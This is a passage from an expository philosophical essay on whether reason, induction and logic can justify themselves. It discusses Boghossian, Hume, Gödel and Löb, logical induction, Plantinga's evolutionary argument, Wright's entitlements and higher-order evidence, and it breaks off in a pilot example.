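These rules let anyone go from "snow is white" to "snow is white tonk the moon is cheese", and then to "the moon is cheese". Crispin Wright pointed out that someone who already reasoned with tonk could construct a rule-circular argument for tonk's rules. Boghossian answers that tonk has no meaning. If A is true and B is false, then "A tonk B" has to be true for the first rule to preserve truth and false for the second to do so. No truth table allows both, so the rules aren't part of any meaning, and his permission doesn't cover them.

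Other invented words cause more trouble. *Meaning and Justification* (Schechter and Enoch 2006) discusses "aqua", one of Boghossian's own examples. The rules for this word let people infer that if something is water, it is aqua, and that if it is aqua, it is H₂O. The word seems meaningful, and its rules never lead from truth to falsehood. But somebody in 1700 couldn't have justified a belief about the composition of water by making up a word.

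Nuel Belnap had suggested a stricter test in 1961, that a new word shouldn't let people derive anything new in their old vocabulary. Tonk fails this test, but so does ordinary classical "not" when it is added to a language that has only "if" and "or". Boghossian later proposed that a responsible person would introduce "aqua" only on the condition that something satisfies both rules. She can't introduce "if" this way, because she would need "if" to state the condition, so nobody can blame her for using it unconditionally.

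Schechter and Enoch find this ingenious but think that the justification now comes from principles about blame, and that meaning has become a side issue. They also want an account that covers perception, memory and induction, where an appeal to meaning seems much less promising. In *How Are Basic Belief-Forming Methods Justified?*, they instead justify basic methods by the projects that people can't carry out without them, an idea they take from Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction.

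These objections don't undermine Boghossian's most useful point, his distinction between reasons that could persuade a doubter and reasons that justify a belief without being able to persuade her. If modus ponens can be justified, the justification is of the second kind, since every argument for it will use some logic that the doubter can reject. Philosophers still dispute where that justification would come from. In *Kripke, Quine, the "Adoption Problem" and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, Boghossian and Wright (2024) return to whether it could be empirical. They also discuss a puzzle descended from Carroll's, about how anyone could adopt a basic rule of logic if she didn't already reason by it.

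### Hume's dilemma

David Hume asked in 1739 what reasoning leads from observed cases to unobserved ones. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished me, so I expect the next loaf to do so too. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs Hume's argument as a dilemma. The inference presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, and we could only support that in one of two ways:

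- **By reason alone.** This can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change.
- **From experience.** Any argument from experience to the unobserved already presupposes the resemblance that it is supposed to support.

Hume concluded that habit, not reasoning, leads people to form these expectations. Huber (2017), in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, explains in terms of information why deduction cannot justify induction. If people's information leaves a question open, no valid deduction from it will answer that question. A being that knew everything would have no open questions, and so no problem of induction.

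James Van Cleve in 1984 and David Papineau in 1992 defended an argument on the second horn:

1. Most inductive inferences so far have had true conclusions.
2. So most inductive inferences have true conclusions.

The argument uses induction but doesn't list the reliability of induction as a premise, so it is rule-circular. If externalists are right and induction is reliable, the argument can justify a person in believing so, much as Alston's track-record argument could for perception.

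The argument could also have counted against induction, because if most past inductions had failed, anyone reasoning inductively from that record would have had to conclude that induction was unreliable. Evans and Thébault (2020), in *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge*, regard a rule-circular argument as vicious only if using the rule guarantees a conclusion in the rule's favour, so they do not consider this one vicious.

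### The counter-inductivist

Counter-induction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. Someone who follows it has seen the sun rise every morning and so expects it not to rise tomorrow. She has made a thousand such predictions, and all of them were wrong. When her friends point this out, she agrees about the record but takes it as support for her rule, because by counter-induction a rule that has always failed should work next time.

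Her argument meets Titelbaum's requirement that an investigation must have some chance of undermining the claim it supports. If her predictions had mostly come true, she would have had to expect the next one to fail. Both her rule and induction are immodest, meaning that each supports its own use given its actual record, hers because it has mostly failed and induction because it has mostly succeeded.

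The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we may trust a way of forming beliefs until it is shown to be unreliable, and that counter-induction has been shown to be unreliable because it has usually led to false conclusions. That is a good reason for most of us to avoid it. However, a rule's past failures are evidence that it will fail again only if the future is likely to resemble the past, which the counter-inductivist denies. Papineau accepts that his argument, which he says is "not supposed to do very much", will persuade neither the counter-inductivist nor a sceptic.

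A different problem arises if someone follows induction until midnight tonight and counter-induction afterwards. Her rule has made the same predictions as ours so far, so it has the same record. If a good record supports a rule, it supports hers as much as ours, even though the two rules will make opposite predictions tomorrow. This is a version of what Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if observed before a certain time and blue otherwise, so all the emeralds observed before that time are both green and grue. We can't tell from a record of success alone which pattern to project into the future. We need some view about which patterns are worth projecting before we can use the record.

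If a person already reasons inductively, she can use induction to examine its own track record. This is a consistency check that she might have failed, so passing it has some value. But passing doesn't distinguish induction from other rules that would also pass, and it gives someone who doubts induction no reason to start using it.

Evans and Thébault suggest that scientists can do better by using one kind of induction to support another, which they call inductive triangulation. For example, astronomers may doubt whether distant objects that nobody has observed resemble nearby ones. They can support the inference by noting that the distant objects they have managed to observe so far did resemble nearby ones. This argument assumes that the future will resemble the past, not that distant objects resemble nearby ones. It can convince someone who doubts only the inference across space. Someone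 who doubts every kind of induction can ask for a justification of each in turn, which leads again to either a regress or a circle.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

Mathematicians can study self-certification much more precisely, because a formal theory has fixed axioms and fixed rules of proof. Let T be Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or any theory that includes it and whose axioms a computer could list. Kurt Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, which turns statements about what T proves into statements of arithmetic. T can then prove some of those statements too. The notation is:

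- T ⊢ P means that T proves P.
- □P is the sentence of arithmetic which states that there is a proof of P in T.
- ⊥ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so ¬□⊥ states that T is consistent.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) is that if T is consistent, it doesn't prove its own consistency:

If T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955:

If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

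In words, T can prove "if there is a proof of P in T, then P" only when it can prove P anyway.

Gödel's theorem follows from Löb's in a few lines:

1. Suppose that T proves its own consistency, so T ⊢ ¬□⊥.
2. Denying a sentence is equivalent to asserting that it implies a contradiction, so T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥.
3. By Löb's theorem, with ⊥ in place of P, T ⊢ ⊥.
4. So T is inconsistent.

Löb's own proof starts with a self-referential sentence L, constructed using Gödel's coding. T proves that L is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P. Now suppose that T ⊢ □P → P.

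1. T proves that L implies □L → P. It can also prove that anyone with proofs of L and of □L could combine them into a proof of P. So T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □P).
2. T can verify any proof that exists, so T ⊢ □L → □□L.
3. From these two results, T ⊢ □L → □P. By the supposition, T ⊢ □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T ⊢ L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves that it does, so T ⊢ □L. By step 3, T ⊢ P.

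For a theory to prove that everything it proves is true, it would have to prove □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") for every sentence P. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent theory of this kind therefore can't prove this about itself, even if everything it proves is true.

The assertion would not have been worth much either, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one asserting its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency. So if such a theory does prove it, we learn that the theory is inconsistent, whereas we learn nothing when Reid's man says that he is honest.

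### Certification by a stronger theory

If we add the sentence "T is consistent" to T as a new axiom, the resulting theory proves T consistent. The new theory can't prove its own consistency, but we can add an axiom for that too. In 1939, Alan Turing studied sequences like this, continuing them past all the finite stages by combining the theories so far and starting again. He showed that sequences of this kind eventually prove every true statement of the form "no number has property F", where F is a property that a computer can check for any given number.

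Solomon Feferman extended the result in 1962 to all the truths of arithmetic. At each stage he added a stronger principle, roughly that if the previous theory proves F of each number separately, then F is true of every number. This does not give mathematicians a way to discover all those truths, because beyond the finite stages they have to choose how to describe the sequence, and knowing that a description is suitable can be as hard as knowing the truths they want from it.

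A proof in a stronger theory that T is consistent also offers little reassurance. The stronger theory contains all of T's axioms, so if T is inconsistent, the stronger theory is too, and its proof is worthless. Anyone who doubts T should doubt the stronger theory at least as much. Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent comes closer to an independent check. It needs only very weak arithmetic plus one strong assumption, about an infinite ordering, that Peano arithmetic can't prove. A mathematician can have separate reasons for accepting that assumption.

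### Probabilities instead of proofs

Systems that assign probabilities to sentences can go further towards trusting themselves. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, considered a system that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. They showed that there is a consistent way to do this such that, for every sentence P and all fractions a and b:

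if a < Pr(P) < b, then Pr(a < Pr(P) < b) = 1.

The system is thus certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, though not always of their exact values. This small uncertainty avoids paradox. Take a sentence S that is equivalent to "the system gives S a probability below one half". If the system gave S less than one half, it would be certain of that, and would have to give S a probability of one. If it gave S more than one half, it would be certain of that too, and would have to give S a probability of zero. So it gives S exactly one half, and gives the same probability to the claim that its own probability for S is just below one half. The result proves only that such an assignment of probabilities exists, and no computer could calculate it.

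*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. It treats its probabilities as market prices for bets on mathematical sentences and revises them every day as a theorem-prover produces new results. The prices are set so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount of money.

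Several kinds of self-trust follow from that condition. Conditional on its later probability for a sentence being above 90 per cent, the algorithm gives the sentence a probability of roughly 90 per cent or more now. It also becomes nearly certain that its axioms yield no contradiction with a proof below a given length, even if that length grows as fast as any computable function of the number of days. Its probability that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of *any* length settles strictly between 0 and 1. This doesn't conflict with Gödel, because the algorithm has learned to expect consistency without proving it. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

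### What the theorems imply about human reason

Gödel's theorem gives no evidence that any theory is unreliable, so it doesn't prove that reason can't be trusted. It applies to Peano arithmetic, in which mathematicians have never found a contradiction, and it would apply to a theory whose every theorem was true. No consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the lack of such a proof isn't a sign of error.

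The theorems also apply only loosely to people, who don't derive their beliefs from a fixed list of axioms and often hold inconsistent beliefs without going on to believe everything. Most of their questions about their own reasoning, such as how often they misjudge probabilities or misremember a conversation, aren't about formal consistency.

Gödel's results justify distrust of reason only if a method must be able to prove its own soundness to deserve trust. This requirement resembles the premise that Sextus's wheel argument depends on, that a source gives knowledge only to people who already know it is reliable. Gödel and Löb showed that even a flawless theory of arithmetic would fail such a test, which seems a better reason to give up the test than to give up arithmetic.

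## Whether reason can be doubted without being used

Carroll's tortoise gave no reason for refusing to infer. Most people who distrust reason do give reasons, such as common biases or the way opinions differ between societies. Thomas Nagel (1997), in *The Last Word*, argues that they thereby rely on the very thing they reject. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To challenge reasoning, a person has to offer considerations against it.
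2. Those considerations count against it only if they are reasons to doubt it.
3. Someone has to assess whether they are good reasons.
4. Assessing reasons is itself reasoning.
5. So anyone who challenges reasoning as a whole relies on reasoning to do so.

A critic may complain that using reason to answer her assumes what is in dispute. Nagel replies that this complaint makes sense only if we can suspend judgement about all reasoning while we weigh the reasons for and against it. We can suspend judgement about a fuel gauge while we look at the evidence, but we can't do the same with all reasoning, because weighing reasons is itself reasoning. He replies similarly to subjectivists, who might say that logic is only what our community happens to accept. He points out that this is a claim about how the world is, so we can compare it with rival claims and ask which is most plausible.

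Nagel's argument defends reasoning as a whole, but not any particular rule or habit of reasoning, except perhaps a little basic logic that every argument uses. This is because people can use one kind of reasoning to criticise another. Hume attacked induction with a largely deductive argument, and psychologists use arithmetic to find out that people misjudge probabilities.

Simon Blackburn, in *Review of Thomas Nagel, The Last Word*, thinks that Nagel also concludes too much from defeating the relativist. Suppose a doctor says that drug trials are more reliable when neither patients nor staff know who received the drug, and a relativist answers, "That is just us." The doctor can reply that nobody has a better way to test drugs. She wins the argument, but she has established only a fact about drug trials. Nagel goes on to say that when we think, we submit to an order of reasons that we did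 not create. Blackburn doubts that winning arguments about drugs, or about whether 2 + 2 = 4, can establish such a sweeping claim.

### The charge of self-contradiction

The philosopher Harvey Siegel accuses the sceptic of a performative contradiction, a conflict between what someone says and the act of saying it. Saying "I am not speaking" aloud is an example. Siegel argues that anyone who seriously asks for a justification of rationality already accepts that justifications matter. He concludes that rationality justifies itself.

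Fennell (2003), in *Can Rationality Justify Itself?*, agrees about the contradiction but thinks the conclusion doesn't follow. The claim that rationality can justify itself might mean that we can answer every rational attack on it, or that we can give an independent, non-circular argument for it. Siegel has argued only for the first. Fennell asks where the demonstration would be if nobody ever attacked rationality. He is also more worried about students who ignore reasons because they are tired or cynical, or because nobody taught them to care. They don't contradict themselves, since they aren't arguing. Fennell thinks people come to respect reasons through a kind of initiation, which no argument could replace because arguments only move people who already respect reasons.

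Siegel replies that Fennell has confused whether a reason is good with whether anyone recognises that it is. Fennell denies that a reason has any force until someone recognises it. Siegel seems to be right. If the bookkeeper's missing receipt is in a drawer, it is good evidence against her total whether or not anyone opens the drawer. But the distinction doesn't help him show that rationality justifies itself, because good reasons could exist even if people were very bad at finding them.

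### The Pyrrhonian reply

Siegel's charge assumes that the sceptic believes her own argument, and a Pyrrhonist doesn't have to. Machuca, in *Global Evolutionary Arguments*, describes a sceptic who argues only from standards that her opponents accept. An auditor can do the same to a company. If the company's own accounting rules imply that its accounts are worthless, the company has a problem even if the auditor thinks the rules are silly. Against someone who trusts reason, the argument might go:

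1. You think that you should accept a belief only if you can defend it without arguing in a circle, going on for ever or making an arbitrary assumption.
2. Every defence of your belief that your reasoning is reliable does one of these things.
3. So, by your own standards, you should suspend judgement about whether your reasoning is reliable.

Once the opponent has seen the problem, the sceptic can discard all three statements. Sextus compared sceptical arguments to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they flush out, and to a ladder that someone kicks away after climbing it. If the opponent protests that the conclusion undermines the reasoning that led to it, the sceptic can agree and add that the reasoning was the opponent's. W. V. Quine thought that sceptics were similarly entitled to assume science in order to refute it. This would be a *reductio ad absurdum*, which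 assumes a view in order to derive an absurdity from it.

This is a good answer to both Nagel and Siegel. The Pyrrhonist relies only on the fact that other people rely on reason, so she can't be shown to contradict herself.

However, a *reductio* doesn't determine which belief the opponent should give up. She could keep trusting her reasoning and drop the standard in step 1 instead. Machuca complains that philosophers who do this accept some circular arguments only because they would otherwise have to accept scepticism. He quotes Andrew Moon, who admits that he is uncomfortable using his faculties to conclude that they are reliable, but does so because he assumes scepticism is false. Machuca adds that nobody has to accept the less objectionable of two objectionable views.

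Machuca is right that disliking a conclusion is no evidence against it. But we have other grounds for doubting the standard in step 1. Alston argued that a demand for prior justification leads to a regress wherever we apply it, and Löb's theorem implies that even a flawless theory of arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true. Someone who considers both could reasonably decide that the standard is her weakest commitment. The Pyrrhonist will ask how she decided, and she will have to say that she used her reasoning. The exchange can continue, but she has not yet had to suspend judgement. Machuca says only that he reacts to these arguments by suspending judgement, and that he can't say whether this is the objectively correct response.

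### Plantinga's evolutionary argument

Some doubts about reason start from biology. Darwin wrote in 1881 of a "horrid doubt" about whether we can trust the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals. He was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions rather than everyday ones. Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, applies the doubt to every belief, in an argument against naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no God or anything like God:

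1. If naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.
2. So anyone who accepts both, and sees this, has a reason to doubt that her faculties are reliable.
3. That gives her a reason to doubt all her beliefs, including her belief in naturalism and evolution.
4. She can't remove the doubt by argument, because she would have to use the same faculties.
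5. So she can't rationally accept both naturalism and evolution.

Plantinga isn't attacking evolution. He thinks that God could have guided it so as to produce reliable minds.

His case for premise 1 is that natural selection favours useful behaviour, and false beliefs can produce useful behaviour too. Suppose Paul, a prehistoric man, meets a hungry tiger. He might run away because he thinks it will eat him. Or he might want to pet it and believe that the best way to pet a tiger is to run away from it. He might even think that every plant and animal is a witch. Nearly all his beliefs, such as "that witch is coming towards me", would then be false but just as useful.

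Plantinga also argues that if naturalism is true, the content of a belief (what the belief is about) probably has no effect on behaviour, since the physical properties of nerves are enough to explain how muscles move. He suggests some rough figures:

| Possibility | Its probability, given naturalism and evolution | Probability that our faculties are reliable, if so |
|---|---|---|
| Content affects behaviour | 0.3 | 0.9 |
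| Content has no effect | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The overall probability that our faculties are reliable is then (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.41. Plantinga says that we can change the figures a good deal without changing the result much, but the result depends heavily on how likely it is that content affects behaviour, which is disputed. It rises to 0.55 if both possibilities are equally likely, and to 0.83 if someone is 90 per cent sure that content affects behaviour.

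Plantinga's fallback is that nobody can estimate the probability that our faculties are reliable, and he thinks this is enough reason not to trust them. If a thermometer came from a factory whose owner hated technology and sabotaged some of the products, we wouldn't trust it, even though we couldn't say how likely it was to be faulty. That is a fair point about thermometers, though we would change our minds if the thermometer agreed with several others. Plantinga's premise 4 rules out any similar check on our faculties taken together.

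Plantinga reports a more extreme figure for someone with 1,000 independent beliefs, each as likely to be false as true. The probability that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 1 in 10⁵⁸. But beliefs from the same source are rarely independent. If Paul's eyes are good enough to locate one tiger, they will probably locate the next one. Suppose his eyesight is equally likely to be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Each belief it produces still has an even chance of being true, but the probability that his eyesight is reliable is one half.

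### Why selection might favour true beliefs

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, defend the opposite view. Animals have to deal with their surroundings to survive, and in animals that have beliefs, those beliefs guide what they do. True beliefs are usually better guides than false ones, so natural selection will tend to remove brain structures that produce false beliefs.

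Boudry and Vlerick don't expect selection to favour accuracy in every case. It may favour a quick method over a more accurate one. It may also favour whichever kind of error does less harm, since running from ten harmless noises is less dangerous than ignoring one tiger. And a method that worked well for our ancestors may mislead people in a modern environment. Plantinga notes that many organisms survive without any beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick answer that most organisms also survive without wings, but wings are still useful to birds.

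Paul's odd beliefs seem much less useful when he has to act on them more than once. His theory about petting saves him from the tiger, but if he applies it to his children, he will run away from them too. His beliefs about witches would serve him better, but only because they contain so much truth, since he is right about where the thing running towards him is and how fast it is moving, even though he is wrong that it is a witch.

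Law (2012), in *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism refuted*, replies to the claim that content has no effect. In his example, reported by Boudry and Vlerick, a certain state of mind, together with thirst, usually makes people walk five miles south. That state is probably the belief that there is water five miles south, and is very unlikely to be the belief that there is water five miles north. So even if content doesn't cause behaviour, what people do is a guide to what they believe, and selection for useful behaviour will still tend to favour true beliefs. If this is right, the figure of 0.2 in Plantinga's table is too low.

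The case that natural selection favors true beliefs is much stronger for beliefs about tigers and water than for beliefs about logic or philosophy. As Plantinga says, hardly anyone needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. Boudry and Vlerick think that Plantinga wrongly lumps scientific beliefs together with common sense, and that we can be confident in evolutionary theory even if our faculties aren't completely reliable. That seems right, but the confidence would then have to come from how scientists test their theories rather than from natural selection.

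### Self-defeat and circularity

Machuca considers an evolutionary argument that nobody has reason to trust any human faculty. The argument defeats itself, because people used those same faculties to discover evolution and draw the conclusion. But the opposing argument, that selection favours reliable faculties, is epistemically circular for the same reason. Machuca suggests that people who accept evolution may therefore have to suspend judgement about whether their faculties are reliable.

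Plantinga can accept the self-defeat, since he wants to show that it is irrational to believe in both naturalism and evolution. If a naturalist ignores his argument because it is one more product of her unreliable mind, she goes back to trusting her mind and accepting naturalism, and the argument applies to her again. Machuca quotes Plantinga's remark that after a few rounds of this loop, we might be excused for giving up and joining Hume in a game of backgammon.

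An argument can defeat itself and still be worrying. Suppose a woman takes a pill and then reads on the bottle that these pills make people misread labels. If the label does say that, she can't trust her reading of it. But she would be foolish to carry on as if she had read nothing. So pointing out that Plantinga's argument defeats itself isn't enough to answer it. The objections to premise 1 are a better reply.

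Those objections rely on biology, and so on human reasoning, but they are better than Roxanne's ten readings of her fuel gauge, because biologists could have found that selection usually favours false beliefs. They did find conditions in which it favours particular errors. Someone who already trusts reasoning can therefore learn from biology where to trust it less, but someone who doubts all reasoning will compare this use of biology to Alston's crystal ball. In a passage Machuca quotes, Quine made a more modest claim. He took for granted that induction works and said that Darwin's theory, if true, helps to explain why.

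### Trust without an argument

Perhaps people are entitled to trust reason without an argument. Thomas Reid thought that the reliability of our faculties was a "first principle", a self-evident truth that we don't derive from anything else. He could therefore ridicule attempts to prove that reason is reliable and still not be a sceptic. He also thought it arbitrary to trust reason while doubting the senses, since both "came out of the same shop".

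The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how anyone could know directly that our faculties are reliable. We can see just by thinking that all triangles have three angles, but we can't learn by thinking alone that our faculties are reliable, because they could have been unreliable. Reid answered that we know it by common sense. If we then ask how we know that common sense is reliable, the only answer seems to be common sense again. This is even easier than compiling a track record, and it seems no better than asking the man in Reid's example whether he is honest.

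In his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty* in 1969, Ludwig Wittgenstein compared some propositions to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. A historian who doubts the date of a letter takes it for granted that the world existed before she was born. If she doubted that as well, she would have no way to investigate the date. Wittgenstein thought that no investigation can start unless the investigator leaves some things undoubted, however much time they have to check them. He thought that we neither know nor justify these hinges, and he may have thought that they are neither true nor false. This last view is hard to accept for a claim such as "the senses are reliable", which looks like it could be false.

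In *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, Crispin Wright treats hinges as claims that are true or false, and argues that we can be entitled to trust them without evidence. When I look out of the window to check the weather, I take it for granted that my eyes are working. I could have them tested, but then I would be taking the test for granted. Wright compares entitlements to legal or moral rights, which people have whether or not they know about them. A small child can therefore be justified in believing what she sees, even if she has never wondered whether her eyes are reliable.

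He thinks sceptics rely on the incoherent ideal of accepting nothing without evidence. Wishing that all our beliefs rested on evidence is like wishing that everyone could be at the front of the queue, because we can't decide what counts as evidence for what unless we already accept some other things.

Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that this gives us only a practical reason to trust hinges. Wright replies that a practical reason can also be an epistemic one if the goal is to find the truth, but he admits that serving this goal isn't enough. Suppose a demon offers to teach me powerful new methods of mathematical proof if I can bring myself to believe, without proof, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The belief would help me discover many truths, but there would still be something wrong with it. Wright therefore adds that trust must not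 compromise our standards for good reasoning. He thinks that trusting hinges passes this test, because no coherent set of standards could forbid what every inquiry requires.

### Stroud's objection

Barry Stroud raised a general problem for arguments of this kind in *Transcendental Arguments* (1968). A transcendental argument starts from something that even a sceptic accepts, such as that we think or speak, and tries to work out what must be true for that to be possible. Stroud objected that it always seems to be enough for us to *believe* the argument's conclusion, whether or not it is true. Showing that it is true would take a further premise, such as that a statement has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who had established that premise could use it directly against the sceptic, without the transcendental argument.

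Nagel's argument has the same gap. Even if we can't think without relying on reason, it doesn't follow that reason is reliable. One of Wright's own examples illustrates this. If I seriously doubt my only tape measure, I can still use it and treat the results as a working assumption, but I can't reasonably become confident in them just because I have no other tape measure.

Wright could say that he set out to show only that it is rational to trust hinges, not that they are true. That is a fair answer, but it makes entitlement a rather weak reassurance. Creatures whose reasoning was hopeless would also have to trust it to inquire into anything, and they would apparently be just as entitled to that trust.

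Wright also admits that he has no general way to tell entitlements from prejudices, and calls this perhaps the biggest challenge for his view. His argument does suggest a partial test, which is whether people could keep inquiring without trusting a particular inference or memory. They have to trust some inferences and some memories to inquire at all, but they don't have to trust their quick guesses about probability or their memory of an old conversation. They therefore can't excuse errors in these by saying that everyone has to trust something.

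## How far to trust your own reasoning when you know it errs

People can't do without reasoning, but they can decide how much confidence to place in a particular piece of it. The bookkeeper gets one total in ten wrong, so 90 per cent confidence in each seems a sensible allowance for error. But Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise* of 1739, that anyone who keeps making this allowance consistently will end up believing nothing.

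### Hume's repeated doubts

Hume starts with arithmetic. Its rules are certain, but people misapply them, so our confidence in a result should depend on how often we have been right in similar cases. Mathematicians grow surer of a new proof each time they go over it, and surer still when their friends approve it. Merchants don't rely on a clerk's skill alone. They also lay out their accounts in a way that makes the totals more trustworthy. Hume concludes that all knowledge "degenerates into probability".

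But an estimate of our own reliability is also a judgement that might be wrong. Hume says that reason therefore obliges us to allow for error in the estimate, then for error in that allowance, and so on for ever. He thinks that each allowance weakens the original belief a little and that, because nothing finite can survive endless decreases, the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

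Hume didn't think anyone had ever reached this point. He thought we can't help judging any more than we can help breathing, and that after a round or two of such reflection the effort becomes so unnatural that further doubts hardly affect us. He used the argument to support his view that belief depends more on feeling than on thought. But he didn't expect his readers to find a mistake in it, and if there is none, people keep their beliefs only by failing to reason consistently.

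Many readers have thought the mistake was obvious. David Stove called the argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius", according to *Scepticism with regard to Reason*. Its reputation has since improved. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, finds that most writers on it in recent decades think it at least partly defensible, though Millican does not.

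### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

In Millican's example, I have to solve a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if I get it wrong. I have solved 95 per cent of such equations correctly, so I should be willing to pay $50 for insurance against a mistake. That reasoning is sound, but Hume would have me ask how reliable my estimate of 95 per cent is. If I answer "95 per cent" again and multiply, my confidence falls to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. If I carry on, it falls below one half after 14 factors and to about 0.6 per cent after 100, when I should apparently be willing to pay $994 for the insurance.

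Growing doubt shouldn't reduce the probability of my solution to zero, because zero means certainty that it is wrong. Millican suggests that Hume had a different scale in mind, on which 1 is certainty that a claim is true, −1 is certainty that it is false and 0 is indifference. A record of 95 successes and 5 failures then scores (95 − 5) ÷ 100, or 0.9. On this scale Hume's argument can sensibly end at 0, but the scale doesn't justify multiplying.

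Multiplying leaves out the possibility that my estimate is wrong and my solution is right anyway. The full rule has two parts:

Pr(solution right) = Pr(solution right if estimate right) × Pr(estimate right) + Pr(solution right if estimate wrong) × Pr(estimate wrong)

Hume's procedure keeps only the first product, but even then confidence doesn't have to fall to zero. The product 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × 24/25, continued in the same pattern, keeps shrinking but never falls below one half. So Hume's principle that endless decreases must reduce any finite quantity to nothing is false.

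Thomas Reid, and later D. G. C. MacNabb, raised the more basic objection that doubts about an estimate need not lower it. Suppose the bookkeeper thinks she is right nine times in ten, then realises this figure might be wrong. If she thinks her reliability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0, the average is still 0.9, so she should be as confident in today's total as before. Her doubt does affect how she should respond to new evidence. If someone finds a mistake in today's total, she can rule out perfect reliability, and her confidence in tomorrow's should drop to 0.8. If she had been sure her reliability was 0.9, her confidence should have stayed at 0.9 despite the mistake.

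Doubts lower an estimate when it is more likely to be too high than too low. A clerk who believes she is right 99 times in 100 can't be much better than she thinks, but she could be a good deal worse. If she gives a 90 per cent chance to her accuracy being 99 per cent and a 10 per cent chance to its being 79 per cent, her average estimate falls to 97 per cent. That figure already allows for the possible error in her estimate, so she would need a further reason to lower it again.

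Millican argues that she usually won't have one, and that nobody is rationally obliged to keep looking. If I had a record of my past estimates, I could sensibly ask how good I am at estimating my own reliability. The answer might affect what I pay for insurance, but it would hardly change which solution I prefer. It is very hard to imagine a realistic reason to go up another level. Millican also points out that Hume starts from our record of successes and failures but reaches the same sceptical conclusion however good that record is. Hume left the argument out of his 1748 *Enquiry*, which is full of worked examples, and Millican suspects he had seen the problem by then.

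### Probabilities that depend on probabilities for ever

Someone might still insist on going through all the levels. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) works out what happens to a claim whose probability depends on a second claim, whose probability depends on a third, and so on without end. It also shows that an endless series of probabilities about probabilities, such as Hume's, has the same mathematical form.

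Let *a* be the probability of a claim if the next claim in the chain is true, and *b* its probability if the next claim is false. In the simplest case, *a* and *b* are the same at every link. Write p₀ for the probability of the first claim, p₁ for that of the second, and so on. Then:

p₀ = a × p₁ + b × (1 − p₁) = b + (a − b) × p₁

The same equation holds for p₁ and p₂, so we can substitute it in, and keep substituting:

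p₀ = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + (a − b)ⁿ × pₙ

As long as *a* − *b* is between 0 and 1, the last term shrinks towards nothing as the chain gets longer, and the rest adds up to:

b / (1 − a + b)

Suppose that 99 per cent of the daughters of bacteria with a certain trait have it too, and that 4 per cent of the daughters of bacteria without it develop it anyway. With *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.04, the limit is 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.8. A bacterium at the end of a long line of descent therefore has an 80 per cent chance of having the trait, and it hardly matters whether its distant ancestor did:

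| Generations since the ancestor | Chance of the trait if the ancestor had it | Chance if the ancestor lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 4% |
| 10 | 92% | 32% |
| 50 | 82% | 74% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 79.5% |

Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this effect "fading foundations". Hume's multiplication is the special case in which *b* is zero, so a claim has no chance of being true unless the next one is. The limit is then zero for any fixed *a* below 1. If *b* is above zero, some probability remains even after an infinite series of doubts.

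This answers Hume's arithmetic, but it does less to answer the Pyrrhonists, who denied that an endless chain of reasons could justify anything. *A Note Concerning Infinite Regresses of Deferred Justification* argues that an infinite regress doesn't justify the beliefs in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples, given the grounds on which people would hold them. That seems right about the bacteria. Anyone who works out the figure of 80 per cent must first know the figures of 99 and 4 per cent, which she would learn by counting bacteria in a laboratory. Her belief depends on that count, and she doesn't need a reason for each of infinitely many claims.

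### A pilot at high altitude

Hume's doubts apply to everyone's judgements all the time. A more pressing kind arises when someone learns that her own reasoning may have gone wrong today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives a version of the standard example. A pilot, Aisha, wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, which is what the readings support. Then she notices that her altitude puts her at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while they still feel clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get it right only half the time.

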